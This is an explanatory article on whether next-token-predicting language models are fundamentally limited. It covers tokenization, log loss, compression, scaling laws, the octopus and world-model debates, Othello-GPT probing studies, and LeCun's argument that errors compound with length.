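# Whether autoregressive language models are fundamentally limited, and why forecasts of their progress came in low

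## How a next-token predictor works, and what it could mean to call it limited

An autoregressive language model is a computer program that writes text one small unit at a time, choosing each unit based on all the text before it. Its developers first train it on a single task, predicting the next unit in an enormous body of existing text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on models of this kind. Many researchers have argued that such models could never gain some abilities, however much computation and data they were given.

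Any such limit must be consistent with what these systems could do by December 2026. The Hindustan Times reported in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) that mathematicians had used AI since September to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the prime numbers. In tests by the nonprofit METR, the strongest models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, though they still fell short of people on work that called for judgment (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026).

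### Tokens, probabilities and log loss

The units are tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Developers usually choose them by byte-pair encoding, which *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates with the string abcababc. The most frequent neighbouring pair is ab, so the procedure replaces it with a new symbol, d, which gives dcddc. The most frequent pair is now dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. On English text from the internet, the same procedure yields a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most common words are a single token.

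Some failures that look like failures of reasoning come from how text is split into tokens. A model that receives "strawberry" as one or two tokens never gets the letters as separate inputs, so it can miscount the r's. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) lists this error among the weaknesses of next-token prediction, but a model that predicted the next character would be just as autoregressive and would get each letter separately.

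A language model gives a probability to every sequence of tokens by way of the chain rule:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)\cdots p(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a toy model writes weather reports exactly three tokens long. The first token is "Rain" with probability 0.6 and "Snow" with probability 0.4. Here are two of its possible reports.

| First token | Second token, given the first | Third token, given both | Whole report |
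|---|---|---|---|
| Rain: 0.6 | fell: 0.6 | heavily: 0.6 | 0.216 |
| Snow: 0.4 | fell: 0.9 | overnight: 0.8 | 0.288 |

Training scores the model by log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If the real report was "Snow fell overnight", the losses for the three tokens are 0.916, 0.105 and 0.223 (in natural logarithms), an average of 0.415. If the model had given "Snow" a probability of only 0.04, the loss for that token would have been 3.219, so log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. An optimisation procedure then slightly changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to lower the average, and repeats this over the whole body of text. Meta's Llama 3 models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to Baptista and colleagues. The average can never reach zero, because text is not fully predictable.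 It is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the text.

### The forward pass and sampling

A language model computes the probabilities for the next token in one forward pass, a single run of the network. Most current models use a network design called the transformer, which replaces every token in the text so far with a vector, a list of numbers, and then updates these vectors in a stack of layers. Each layer begins with attention, which adds a weighted average of information from other positions to each position's vector, with weights that depend on what those positions contain. A small neural network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Because the number of layers is fixed, so is the number of successive steps of computation that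 can go into a single token.

To generate text, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At a temperature near zero, the program takes the most likely token every time, which is called greedy generation.

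In the toy model, greedy generation picks "Rain", then "fell", then "heavily", and so misses "Snow fell overnight", the most likely report. The greedy rule causes this error, though Wyatt and colleagues count such short-sightedness against next-token prediction. Sampling at random from the model's probabilities produces "Snow fell overnight" 28.8 per cent of the time, exactly its probability. A correct probability for the first token also takes account of everything that could follow it, because the 0.4 for "Snow", for example, is the sum of the probabilities of every report that begins with that word.

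### What the chain rule leaves open

As a statement about what can be written, the chain rule excludes nothing. By definition p(x₂ | x₁) is p(x₁, x₂) divided by p(x₁), and p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) is p(x₁, x₂, x₃) divided by p(x₁, x₂). Multiply the three factors and everything cancels except the probability of the whole sequence. The factorisation therefore holds for any joint distribution, as Chen (2026) points out in *How Generative Models Generate*. If the proofs of a great mathematician follow some distribution, then that distribution has next-token probabilities, and a machine that sampled from them would write proofs of the same quality. (The converse needs a little care. Some sets of next-token probabilities put weight on texts that never end, a case that *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) sets aside by assumption.)

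A theorem or an experiment can rule out an efficient way to compute the next-token probabilities, or a way to learn them from data. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example in which a program must write random large numbers, each followed by its prime factors. A program that works from left to right and keeps no private notes cannot do this efficiently unless factoring is easy, whereas a program that may write the factors first only has to multiply them. The distribution over finished texts is the same in both cases, and only the amount of computation needed for the individual steps differs.

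Some questions about a whole text are hard to answer even when every next-token probability is quick to compute. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes models of this kind for which finding the single most probable complete text can be hard. With ten thousand tokens to choose from, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ texts of a hundred tokens, far too many to compare. According to *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025), even computing the probability that a text will end in the word "love" requires a sum over a comparable number of sequences. A model can therefore be excellent at continuing a text without providing a quick way to find the best text that meets some condition at its end.

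During training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens, which is called teacher forcing. When it generates text, it predicts from tokens it has already generated, including any mistakes. A model that predicts text written by others well won't necessarily predict well after its own mistakes, and several arguments that these models are fundamentally limited start from this mismatch.

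### What a scaling law predicts

Scaling means training with more computation, data and parameters while the basic method stays the same. Log loss then tends to fall along a smooth curve, and researchers fit a formula, a scaling law, to that curve. For computation C the usual form is

$$L(C)=L_\infty+a\,C^{-b}$$

where L∞ is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes, and a and b are positive constants fitted to smaller training runs. The second term falls as a power of computation, and slowly. If b were 0.05, ten times the computation would cut that term by about 11 per cent, and halving it would take roughly a million times the computation.

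The formula predicts only average loss, so small predicted gains do not mean that a model's abilities will stagnate. In a text of a thousand tokens, a single token may carry the crucial step of an argument. If a better model raises the probability of that token from 1 per cent to 90 per cent and leaves the other 999 unchanged, the average loss falls by only 0.0045, yet the model goes from almost always missing the step to usually getting it. The formula does not identify which tokens will improve, or at what loss a given ability will appear. A good fit over past training runs also does not prove that the curve will continue, and the formula leaves out whatever developers add after this stage of training.

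### What the systems of 2026 add

Additions to a basic next-token predictor can make it much more capable. The simplest is chain of thought, intermediate text that a model writes before its answer and can then read back. Each token of this text requires another forward pass, so a model can make thousands of passes on a hard question before it starts to answer, and the text keeps its partial results available. The reasoning in the text can be wrong even when the answer is right. Baptista and colleagues asked a model with three billion parameters whether a man who drives a route one morning and drives it in reverse the next must be at some point on the route at the same time on both days. It correctly answered yes, but its explanation placed him in the same city at the end of both trips, when the second trip ends where the first began. One small model's error is weak evidence about how much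 larger models behave.

Post-training is any training that follows next-token prediction on general text. One kind, fine-tuning, keeps the log loss and changes the data to examples of the desired behaviour. Reinforcement learning changes the objective itself. The model writes complete outputs, a reward function r scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to increase

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

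The first term is the average reward of the model's own outputs. The second is a penalty, with weight β, for drifting too far from the model's starting point, the reference model π_ref. Baptista and colleagues give this form for rewards that approximate human preferences. After such training, the model still produces one token at a time, but it is no longer accurate to call it "trained only to predict the next token", because the reward applies to the whole output and the model was also trained on text it generated itself.

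The reward can also come from a verifier, a program or procedure that checks whether an output or a step is correct. Test suites do this for software, and mathematical proofs can be written in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where such checks exist, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. As an example of the harder case, the article describes how models designed new AI evaluations for METR, whose staff judged none of them useful.

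Verifiers help after training too, since a system can generate many attempts and keep those that pass. A model can also use tools. It writes a command, the surrounding software runs it, and the result comes back as more tokens for the model to read. A calculator gives the model exact arithmetic, and a file system gives it a memory outside its own network.

### Five different claims

People who call language models limited may mean any of five things, and evidence for one often has little bearing on the others. Wyatt and colleagues, for instance, attribute accumulating errors, awkward token boundaries, misleading training signals and the compute required for attention to next-token prediction. But that compute grows with the square of the text's length because a transformer compares every position with every other. Baptista and colleagues describe other networks that predict next tokens using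 compute proportional to length.

A limit on left-to-right generation would come from the order of writing, because the model cannot erase a token once it has written it and can only add a correction later. The argument that errors compound with length and theorems about which distributions a program can sample in a fixed order are claims of this type. The limit that Arnon and colleagues describe holds for any training procedure, attention mechanism and depth, provided that each step is efficient. Better data or a new network would therefore not remove it, but enough private memory or access to outside resources would.

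A separate criticism concerns the training objective. According to Wyatt and colleagues, Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that teacher forcing, in which a model predicts each token from the correct preceding ones, lets the model exploit those tokens instead of learning to plan. In path-finding tasks, models reached perfect accuracy in training but failed completely when they had to produce the path on their own. If they are right, a better training signal could teach the same network to write the same answer in the same order.

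Claims about the transformer are about a network architecture. Chen distinguishes this architecture from autoregression, a way of modelling sequences that recurrent networks can also use to generate text token by token. Proofs that a network of fixed depth cannot finish certain computations in one forward pass are about the architecture, and they matter less in practice because chain of thought lets a model use many passes. Wyatt and colleagues criticise next-token prediction but doubt that the transformer is to blame. They cite work on GPT-J-6B, an older model with six billion parameters, in which researchers used vectors from the middle layers to predict two or three tokens ahead.

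Some critics object instead to text as data. They argue that words alone carry too little information for a system to learn how the physical world behaves, so it will lack a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change. This objection would apply to any network that learned from the same text, in any order and with any objective, but not to a transformer that also learns from images, sound and video. Developers can convert these into sequences and process them in much the same way as text.

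The broadest claim is about the complete system, including its post-training, tools and verifiers, and most forecasts of what AI would or would not do were about such systems. A single success refutes a claim that a complete system can never do a given thing. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, however, does not affect a theorem about a single forward pass, and that theorem does not limit a system that runs millions of passes and checks its own work. Failure is harder to interpret, because a low score on one date may be temporary. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated its agents' unaided success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours at 35 per cent in October, up from 13 per cent in March.

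## Whether predicting text can teach a model about the world

Some critics argue that text contains too little information about the world, in which case training a larger network on the same text would not help. Those who disagree say that text contains a great deal of this information, and that a model must extract it to predict well. Their view grew out of experiments on printed English that are older than almost all computers.

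### How predictable English is

The mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), had people do what language models do now. A subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, with the space counted as a twenty-seventh letter. After a wrong guess, the subject was told the correct letter and went on to the next. One subject guessed 89 of a passage's 129 letters correctly and made most of the errors at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways.

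In a longer experiment, the subject kept guessing each letter until it was right, and Shannon counted the guesses. With no context, the best first guess is a space, which is right 18 per cent of the time. The subject's first guess was right in 51 samples out of 100 with four preceding letters, and in 80 out of 100 with about a hundred.

Shannon used these counts to estimate the entropy of English, the average number of binary digits, or bits, that the best possible code needs for each letter. If all 27 symbols were equally likely, the entropy would be 4.76 bits. Guess counts give only a range, because different probabilities can produce the same counts. Suppose a subject is right on the first guess 80 per cent of the time and on the second guess otherwise. Every letter might be an 80–20 choice, which gives 0.72 bits per letter, or 60 per cent of the letters might be certain and the rest even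 choices between two, which gives 0.4 bits. For English with about a hundred letters of context, Shannon's range was 0.6 to 1.3 bits.

Shannon attributed the subjects' success to their knowledge of words, idioms, clichés and grammar. This is all knowledge of language, so the experiment alone does not show that prediction requires any other kind of knowledge.

### Prediction as compression

Shannon also noticed that the list of guess counts contains all the information in the passage. If the subject had a twin who always made the same guesses, someone could send the twin only the counts, and the twin could recover each letter by guessing that many times and keeping the last guess. Most of the counts are 1, so the list is much easier to shorten than the original text.

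A computer program can take the place of both twins, because two copies of it make identical predictions. The usual method is arithmetic coding. The toy weather model gives "Snow" a probability of 0.4, then "fell" 0.9, then "overnight" 0.8. The encoder starts with the range from 0 to 1 and assigns the first 60 per cent to "Rain" and the rest, from 0.6 to 1, to "Snow". It then assigns "fell" the first 90 per cent of the "Snow" range, from 0.6 to 0.96, and "overnight" the first 80 per cent of that, from 0.6 to 0.888. Any number in the final range identifies the report, and 0.75 is convenient because its binary form, 0.11, has only two digits after the point.

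The width of the final range is the probability of the report, 0.288, so the ideal code length is −log₂ 0.288, or 1.8 bits. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that, for any text, arithmetic coding needs about −log₂ p bits for each token, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The total is the log loss in base 2, summed over the tokens instead of averaged. Training a model to lower its log loss is therefore the same as training it to compress text.

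Language models are very good compressors. According to *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025), Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, compresses text far better than the standard programs gzip and LZMA2. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) found that models trained mainly on text also compressed other kinds of data better than programs designed for them. Neither comparison is quite fair, since the recipient needs a copy of the model to decompress the data, and at two bytes per parameter Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes.

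A model's size limits how much it can memorize. The 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained its Llama 3 models come to roughly 60 trillion characters. Even compressed to 0.6 bits per character, Shannon's lowest estimate for English, that text would fill about 4.5 terabytes. The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, takes up about 0.8 terabytes. The model is too small to store all of its training text, so it can predict that text well only by using regularities that hold across many passages.

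### Compression as a test of intelligence

Some of those regularities are about the world. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahoney (1999) observed that completing "Roses are ___" seems to require the same knowledge as answering the question "What are roses?" Mahoney proposed compression as an alternative to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

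The argument is short. Let P(s) be the probability that people would produce a string s. A machine that could compute P for every string could answer a question q by drawing an answer a with probability

$$P(a\mid q)=\frac{P(qa)}{P(q)}$$

where qa is the question followed by the answer. Its answers would have the same distribution as human answers, so a judge could not tell them apart. Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2009), added that real judges make the game easier, because they expect people to differ and they overlook some odd replies. Ideal compression is therefore sufficient to win the game but not necessary.

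In 1999 Mahoney tested seven compression programs on *Alice in Wonderland* and Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, with the text reduced to 26 letters and the space. The best program needed 1.86 bits per character for the first book and 1.94 for the second, while experiments with people had put the entropy of English at no more than 1.3. Mahoney then scrambled the books by swapping letters within words, swapping pairs of words or swapping pairs of phrases. Scrambling worsened the results of the better programs more, which suggests that they had made more use of spelling, grammar and meaning.

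Large language models later made it possible to check whether better compression goes with greater ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. To measure compression, they collected recent web pages, code and mathematics papers that the models were unlikely to have met in training, and gave every model the same amount of context. In each of the three areas, the correlation between bits per character and average benchmark score was about −0.95. (It is negative because fewer bits mean better compression.)

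The relationship is remarkably tight across models from different organisations, but it does not prove that compression causes ability, since more computation and better data would improve both. Huang and colleagues also left out poorly trained models, whose scores are noisy, and post-trained models, which no longer predict ordinary text as well. Every benchmark was a written test, so the study did not measure physical skills such as loading a dishwasher.

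### What very good prediction would require

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known version of the argument in an interview transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). His example is a detective novel with a complicated plot, in which the detective reveals the murderer's name on the last page. To predict that word well, a reader has to follow the clues. In Sutskever's view, text is a projection of the world, and a network that compresses text well enough learns a representation of whatever produced it, including people's motives and circumstances.

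Sutskever could also point to an early experiment. Before transformers existed, OpenAI trained a small recurrent network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. One of its neurons came to track whether a review was favourable. Nobody had labelled the reviews, but a reviewer's opinion affects which words come next, so tracking it lowered the log loss.

The detective story shows what perfect prediction would require, but training may produce a model that falls well short of that. The murderer's name is one token among perhaps 100,000 in the story, so predicting it correctly barely lowers the average loss. A model could also do fairly well with a simple rule, such as picking the least suspicious character. The argument is stronger for skills that help in many places, such as keeping track of who knows what, which improves predictions throughout fiction, news and court records.

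Yudkowsky (2023) extended the argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, pointing out that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. The essay again uses the factoring problem, in which someone who lists products of large primes, each followed by its factors, only has to multiply, but a predictor has to factor. Similarly, scientists can run an experiment and write down what happened, but a model that predicts the numbers in their results section from the methods section has to know something about how nature behaves. The training objective therefore continues to reward improvement beyond the level of the people who wrote the text.

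Yudkowsky also concluded that a language model's task is harder than being a human. Commenters on the essay objected that this compares perfect performance at one task with ordinary performance at another. A demanding training objective doesn't determine how well a particular network will perform. For example, nobody expects a language model to factor large numbers unaided, however often they appear in its training data. The objection doesn't affect the narrower conclusion, which is enough to rule out one reason for expecting a ceiling.

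Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* responds to a related complaint, that a next-token predictor is only a predictor, whatever it appears to do. It argues that this confuses levels of description, because people also predict what they will sense next. Knowing what training rewards is not enough to tell us what mechanisms a model develops as a result.

### The octopus on the cable

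In *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument that text cannot teach meaning. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. Those intentions usually concern something outside language. Bender and Koller argue that a system that receives only expressions has no way to learn the relation, because it gets only one side of it.

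Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and gradually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. But when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus can only send vague praise, because it doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. They write that the octopus would fail at this point.

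This is hard to dispute as a claim about definitions. If understanding a word requires contact with the thing it refers to, a system without such contact does not understand the word. But Bender and Koller also made a claim about behaviour, that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. In an appendix, they gave the bear problem to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. One of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". Four replies gave wrong answers (seven, six, ten and five), and one contained no number. Bender and Koller judged that no pure language model could do the sum.

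That judgment proved wrong within months. *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts how the blogger Gwern Branwen tried such prompts on GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, after some careful prompting, gave reasonable advice about the bear. The essay also explains why GPT-2's answers were weak evidence. GPT-2 had learned to continue web text, which includes plenty of fiction in which characters get sums wrong or give terrible advice. A wrong answer could therefore mean either that the model lacked an ability or that the prompt did not elicit it.

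*To Dissect an Octopus* also defends the thought experiment. Bender and Koller meant the bear to illustrate what the octopus lacks, and GPT-3 may have been repeating national park advice instead of inventing a weapon. GPT-3 also needed careful prompting, which counted against it as a helpful companion. But a critic who treats every success as a flaw in the test can never be proved wrong. The essay recalls a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles meant to require common sense. Leora Morgenstern, who had helped propose the challenge, was asked what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She replied that the challenge would then not be the test its designers had thought it was. She turned out to be right about that challenge, but the same reply cannot be correct for every test.

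Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that enough text might suffice. They replied that people keep having new things to say, so the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. This argument assumes that memorising is the only alternative to grasping meaning. But a system that has learned how addition works can answer sums it has never encountered, without having physical objects to count.

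Their second thought experiment involves a model trained on all the Java programs shared on GitHub, without any record of what the programs do when they run. The model would have no basis for saying what a program outputs, because the programs alone do not show how a computer executes them. Bender and Koller acknowledged that real code includes unit tests, short checks that state what a function should return for a given input, but argued that a learner could use these only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

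Next-token prediction seems to remove the need for special equipment. Suppose a file defines a function that reverses a word, followed by a test that says the result for "stone" should equal some string. To predict the string, the model has to compute "enots", and it has to do the same for millions of other tests. Ordinary text contains many other pairs of actions and reported results, such as physics exercises with answers at the back, recipes followed by complaints about the result, and repair manuals. By Bender and Koller's standard, such pairs may count as partial grounding. If they do, the argument applies only to text without them, and no developer trains on text like that.

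They also cited studies of how children learn. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German from it, and English-learning infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a live speaker but not from recordings. Children seem to need someone who is paying attention to the same things they are. But a method that fails with the amount of language a child hears may work with the much larger amount a model receives. By Sutskever's estimate, a person encounters one or two billion words in a lifetime, while a model can learn from trillions.

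The octopus argument is right that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a pile of objects, and neither could a language model without a camera. That is a reason to add a camera, but it does not show that a model trained only on text cannot reason about coconuts.

### The pushed table and the four-year-old

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. His best-known example, from a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, is that an object sitting on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it. LeCun argued that this is too obvious for anyone to write down, so even an extremely powerful successor to GPT-3 would never learn it from text.

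Within about a year, chatbots were answering LeCun's question correctly. By then his example had itself appeared in text, so a correct answer to the exact question proves little, but models also handle variations with trays, carts and boats. Few people write the rule down, but they do write about drinks that slide off trays, luggage that shifts in a car boot and waiters who walk carefully, and a model that predicts such passages well has to use something like the rule. Sutskever noted that, for the same reason, networks that had never received an image still placed red closer to orange than to blue. He also said that visual facts enter text slowly, but there is a lot of text.

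Mahoney had proposed a different limit on what text can teach. A conversation can probably teach anything it can test, so a blind person can correctly say that the sky is blue. But no purely verbal test measures the ability to swim or to recognise a face. A conversation can test whether a model knows what happens when a table is pushed, so text can probably teach it that. A robot that has to push a real table without spilling anything needs more than the ability to describe the result correctly.

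In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), LeCun compared the data a child takes in with the text used to train a large language model. He put the optic nerve's capacity at about 20 megabytes per second, or around 10¹⁵ bytes by the age of four. The training text came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. By these figures, a four-year-old has taken in fifty times as much data as the model, nearly all of it without words.

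The size of this gap varies between accounts. The Decoder's report on a later debate between LeCun and Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, gives the child's total as 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the largest models received. The article repeats the rate of 20 megabytes per second, but at that rate a child would reach 10¹⁴ bytes after 58 days of continuous looking. With 16,000 waking hours by the age of four, the total would be 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

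Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. Two successive moments of vision are nearly identical, and much of the detail, such as the exact flicker of leaves, is useless. LeCun himself gives this as a reason machines should not try to predict every pixel of a video. If most pixels don't matter, the number of bytes in the optic nerve greatly overstates how much information about physics a child receives. Writers leave out most of that detail. Children born blind miss nearly all of the visual data and still learn that objects fall and that things on a table move when the table does, though they can learn from touch and movement.

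The comparison is stronger as a criticism of how efficiently models learn. According to The Decoder, LeCun estimated that a current model trains on 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read, while a child grasps gravity and the permanence of objects within months. Sutskever has come to share part of this concern, and said in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A system that needs far more examples than a person will struggle wherever examples are scarce. That makes progress slower and more expensive, but it does not limit what the system can learn when the data exist.

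LeCun also objects to the use of discrete tokens. A dictionary is finite, so a model can give every possible next word a probability. The possible futures of a video are endless, so no model can give each one a probability. But there are also far too many possible texts to list, so a language model uses the chain rule to divide each text into small choices. A program can divide an image or a robot's movement the same way, by rounding each measurement to one of a few hundred values.

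It is harder to say whether this is a good use of computation. A model that predicts pixels has to use computation on unpredictable detail, and LeCun told the audience that twenty years of such attempts had not produced an understanding of physics. His alternative, an architecture called JEPA, predicts an abstract summary instead of every pixel. If JEPA learns physics from less data, it will be the better method for robots. Even then, a model that predicts pixels might also learn physics, though less efficiently.

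### Looking for a world model inside a network

Researchers have also looked inside networks, since correct answers alone cannot show whether a network represents the world or relies on shallow patterns. They began with a board game because its true state is known exactly. In Othello, players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip their opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on lists of Othello moves. Its only task was to predict the next move, and it received no rules or picture of the board. It almost always predicted legal moves.

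The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts from the transformer's internal vectors whether each square is empty, black or white. The probe was wrong on about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for a transformer with random parameters. A probe might pick up information that the transformer never uses, so they also changed the vectors to represent a board with one disc's colour flipped. The transformer then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The network, later called Othello-GPT, was therefore using an internal representation of the board to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues later found that a much simpler probe works if it classifies discs as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

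In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models of different designs, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, without using labelled examples. They also found that the models had learned similar features, so the original result was not peculiar to one network.

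Other tests show that such a model of the board can be fragile. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) examined two of Li and colleagues' networks, one trained on synthetic games and the other on real championship games. The researchers replaced a network's chosen move with another legal one and let it continue. The network trained on synthetic games still played almost perfectly, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Strong players avoid most of the positions that the rules allow, so predicting their moves probably didn't require the network to learn the rules in full.

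The same study tested large language models on logic puzzles about seating arrangements. A solver with a coherent model of the puzzle should notice when two sets of clues lead to different situations, because some further statements are possible in one and impossible in the other. No model detected more than 60% of these differences. Yet the models were very good at solving the puzzles when the clues settled every seat. Someone who looked only at the solved puzzles would have overestimated what the models had learned.

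*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) reports a similar result in physics. A transformer trained on simulated orbits of planets learned to predict their paths accurately. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, which should be easy for a model that has learned Newton's law of gravity. Its answers did not follow Newton's law, so it had not learned about orbits in a form that carried over to the closely related task of predicting forces.

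Othello-GPT learned to represent a board it was never shown, which refutes the claim that predicting sequences can teach only surface statistics. The experiments also weaken the claim that good prediction guarantees a faithful world model. What a network learns depends heavily on its data, and networks seem to learn more of the underlying rules from varied data, including unusual and clumsy cases, than from a narrow record of skilled behaviour. But all the trained networks here were small and specialised, and the large language models in the puzzle study date from 2024 or earlier, so these specific failures may not occur in models from late 2026.

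### AMI Labs and the robots of 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, to build the alternative. Observer reported in June 2026 that the company had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, which shows that investors take the idea seriously but doesn't show that it works. The company plans to train world models on data from cameras and other sensors, for use in industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and health care.

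Only some of LeCun's recent statements are milder than "never". According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun said in July 2026 that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence. This is consistent with the year's successes in code and mathematics, since both are sequences of symbols. Three weeks earlier, as Observer reported, LeCun had described better language models as one possible path, though a slow one. The two statements imply different forecasts, because a slow path requires more time and money but is not a dead end.

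In the debate with Brown, LeCun's evidence was that no robot could clear a dinner table or fill a dishwasher. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. This was a proof of concept in a factory, where objects and layout vary much less than in a family kitchen, but it shows that a system can now do useful manual work outside a laboratory.

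A second result from the same month bears more directly on language models. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put general-purpose models in control of a simulated humanoid and gave them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. If next-token prediction were useless for physical action, the score should have been close to zero. The failure rate is still too high for a household robot, and a simulator leaves out much of the friction and clutter of a real room.

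Whether such systems refute the critics or support them depends on what each critic claimed. Bender and Koller's thesis was about systems trained only on form, and they wrote that photographs or interaction could supply what was missing. Developers who add images and actions are following that suggestion, so a working robot is not evidence against the thesis. But the thesis has lost much of its relevance, because it no longer describes the leading systems. It would limit AI as a whole only if developers could not add other kinds of data.

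LeCun claims both that text contains too little information about the world and that predicting tokens is the wrong way to learn about the physical world. Developers have partly conceded the first claim by training on images, though Sutskever's main reason for doing so was that it is useful for a system to see. The second claim is harder to defend, because a general-purpose model that grew out of next-token prediction can now control a body, though unreliably, without the new architecture LeCun considers necessary.

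None of this shows how much of the model's physical skill came from text. Sutskever recalled a rough comparison from a high-school mathematics contest that includes diagrams. He was unsure of the figures, but he thought GPT-4 solved about 20 per cent of the problems from text alone and 40 per cent when it could also see the images. For robots, the informative experiment would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with images and one without, then give both the same written description of the room and the same controls.

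## The argument that errors compound with length

LeCun has another argument against language models that training on images or robot data would not answer, because it is about how they generate text. A model that generates one token at a time has some chance of making a mistake at each token, so a longer answer has more chances to go wrong. LeCun presented this argument at a New York University debate in March 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues cite the slide in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025).

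### The formula and its assumptions

Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer off course. If nothing can bring the answer back, the first token is fine with probability 1 − e, the first two with probability (1 − e)², and an answer of n tokens with probability

$$P(n)=(1-e)^n$$

The probability (1 − e)^n falls to one half when n = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − e)). For small e, −ln(1 − e) is close to e, so the probability halves about every 0.69/e tokens.

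| Error per token | Half-life in tokens | Chance that 1,000 tokens are correct | Chance that 100,000 tokens are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 0.004% | effectively zero |
| 0.1% | 693 | 37% | effectively zero |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 90% | 0.005% |

Under LeCun's formula, a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong at any fixed error rate. Sinha and colleagues emphasise that, by the same formula, a small gain in single-step accuracy can greatly extend the length of task a model can complete. A model that improves from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy on single steps can go ten times as far before its chance of success drops to one half. In *Why Energy-Based Models?*, a draft essay, Miranda (2026) suggests that language models became useful for long tasks in this way, as developers used more data, computation and post-training to reduce the error rate e until the models could write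 as much as users needed. If that is the whole explanation, LeCun's formula is right about these systems, but the limit it implies is too far away to matter for most purposes.

A more basic problem is that the formula relies on three assumptions, which Miranda (2026) names in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model can never repair an error. The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about whether real systems satisfy these assumptions.

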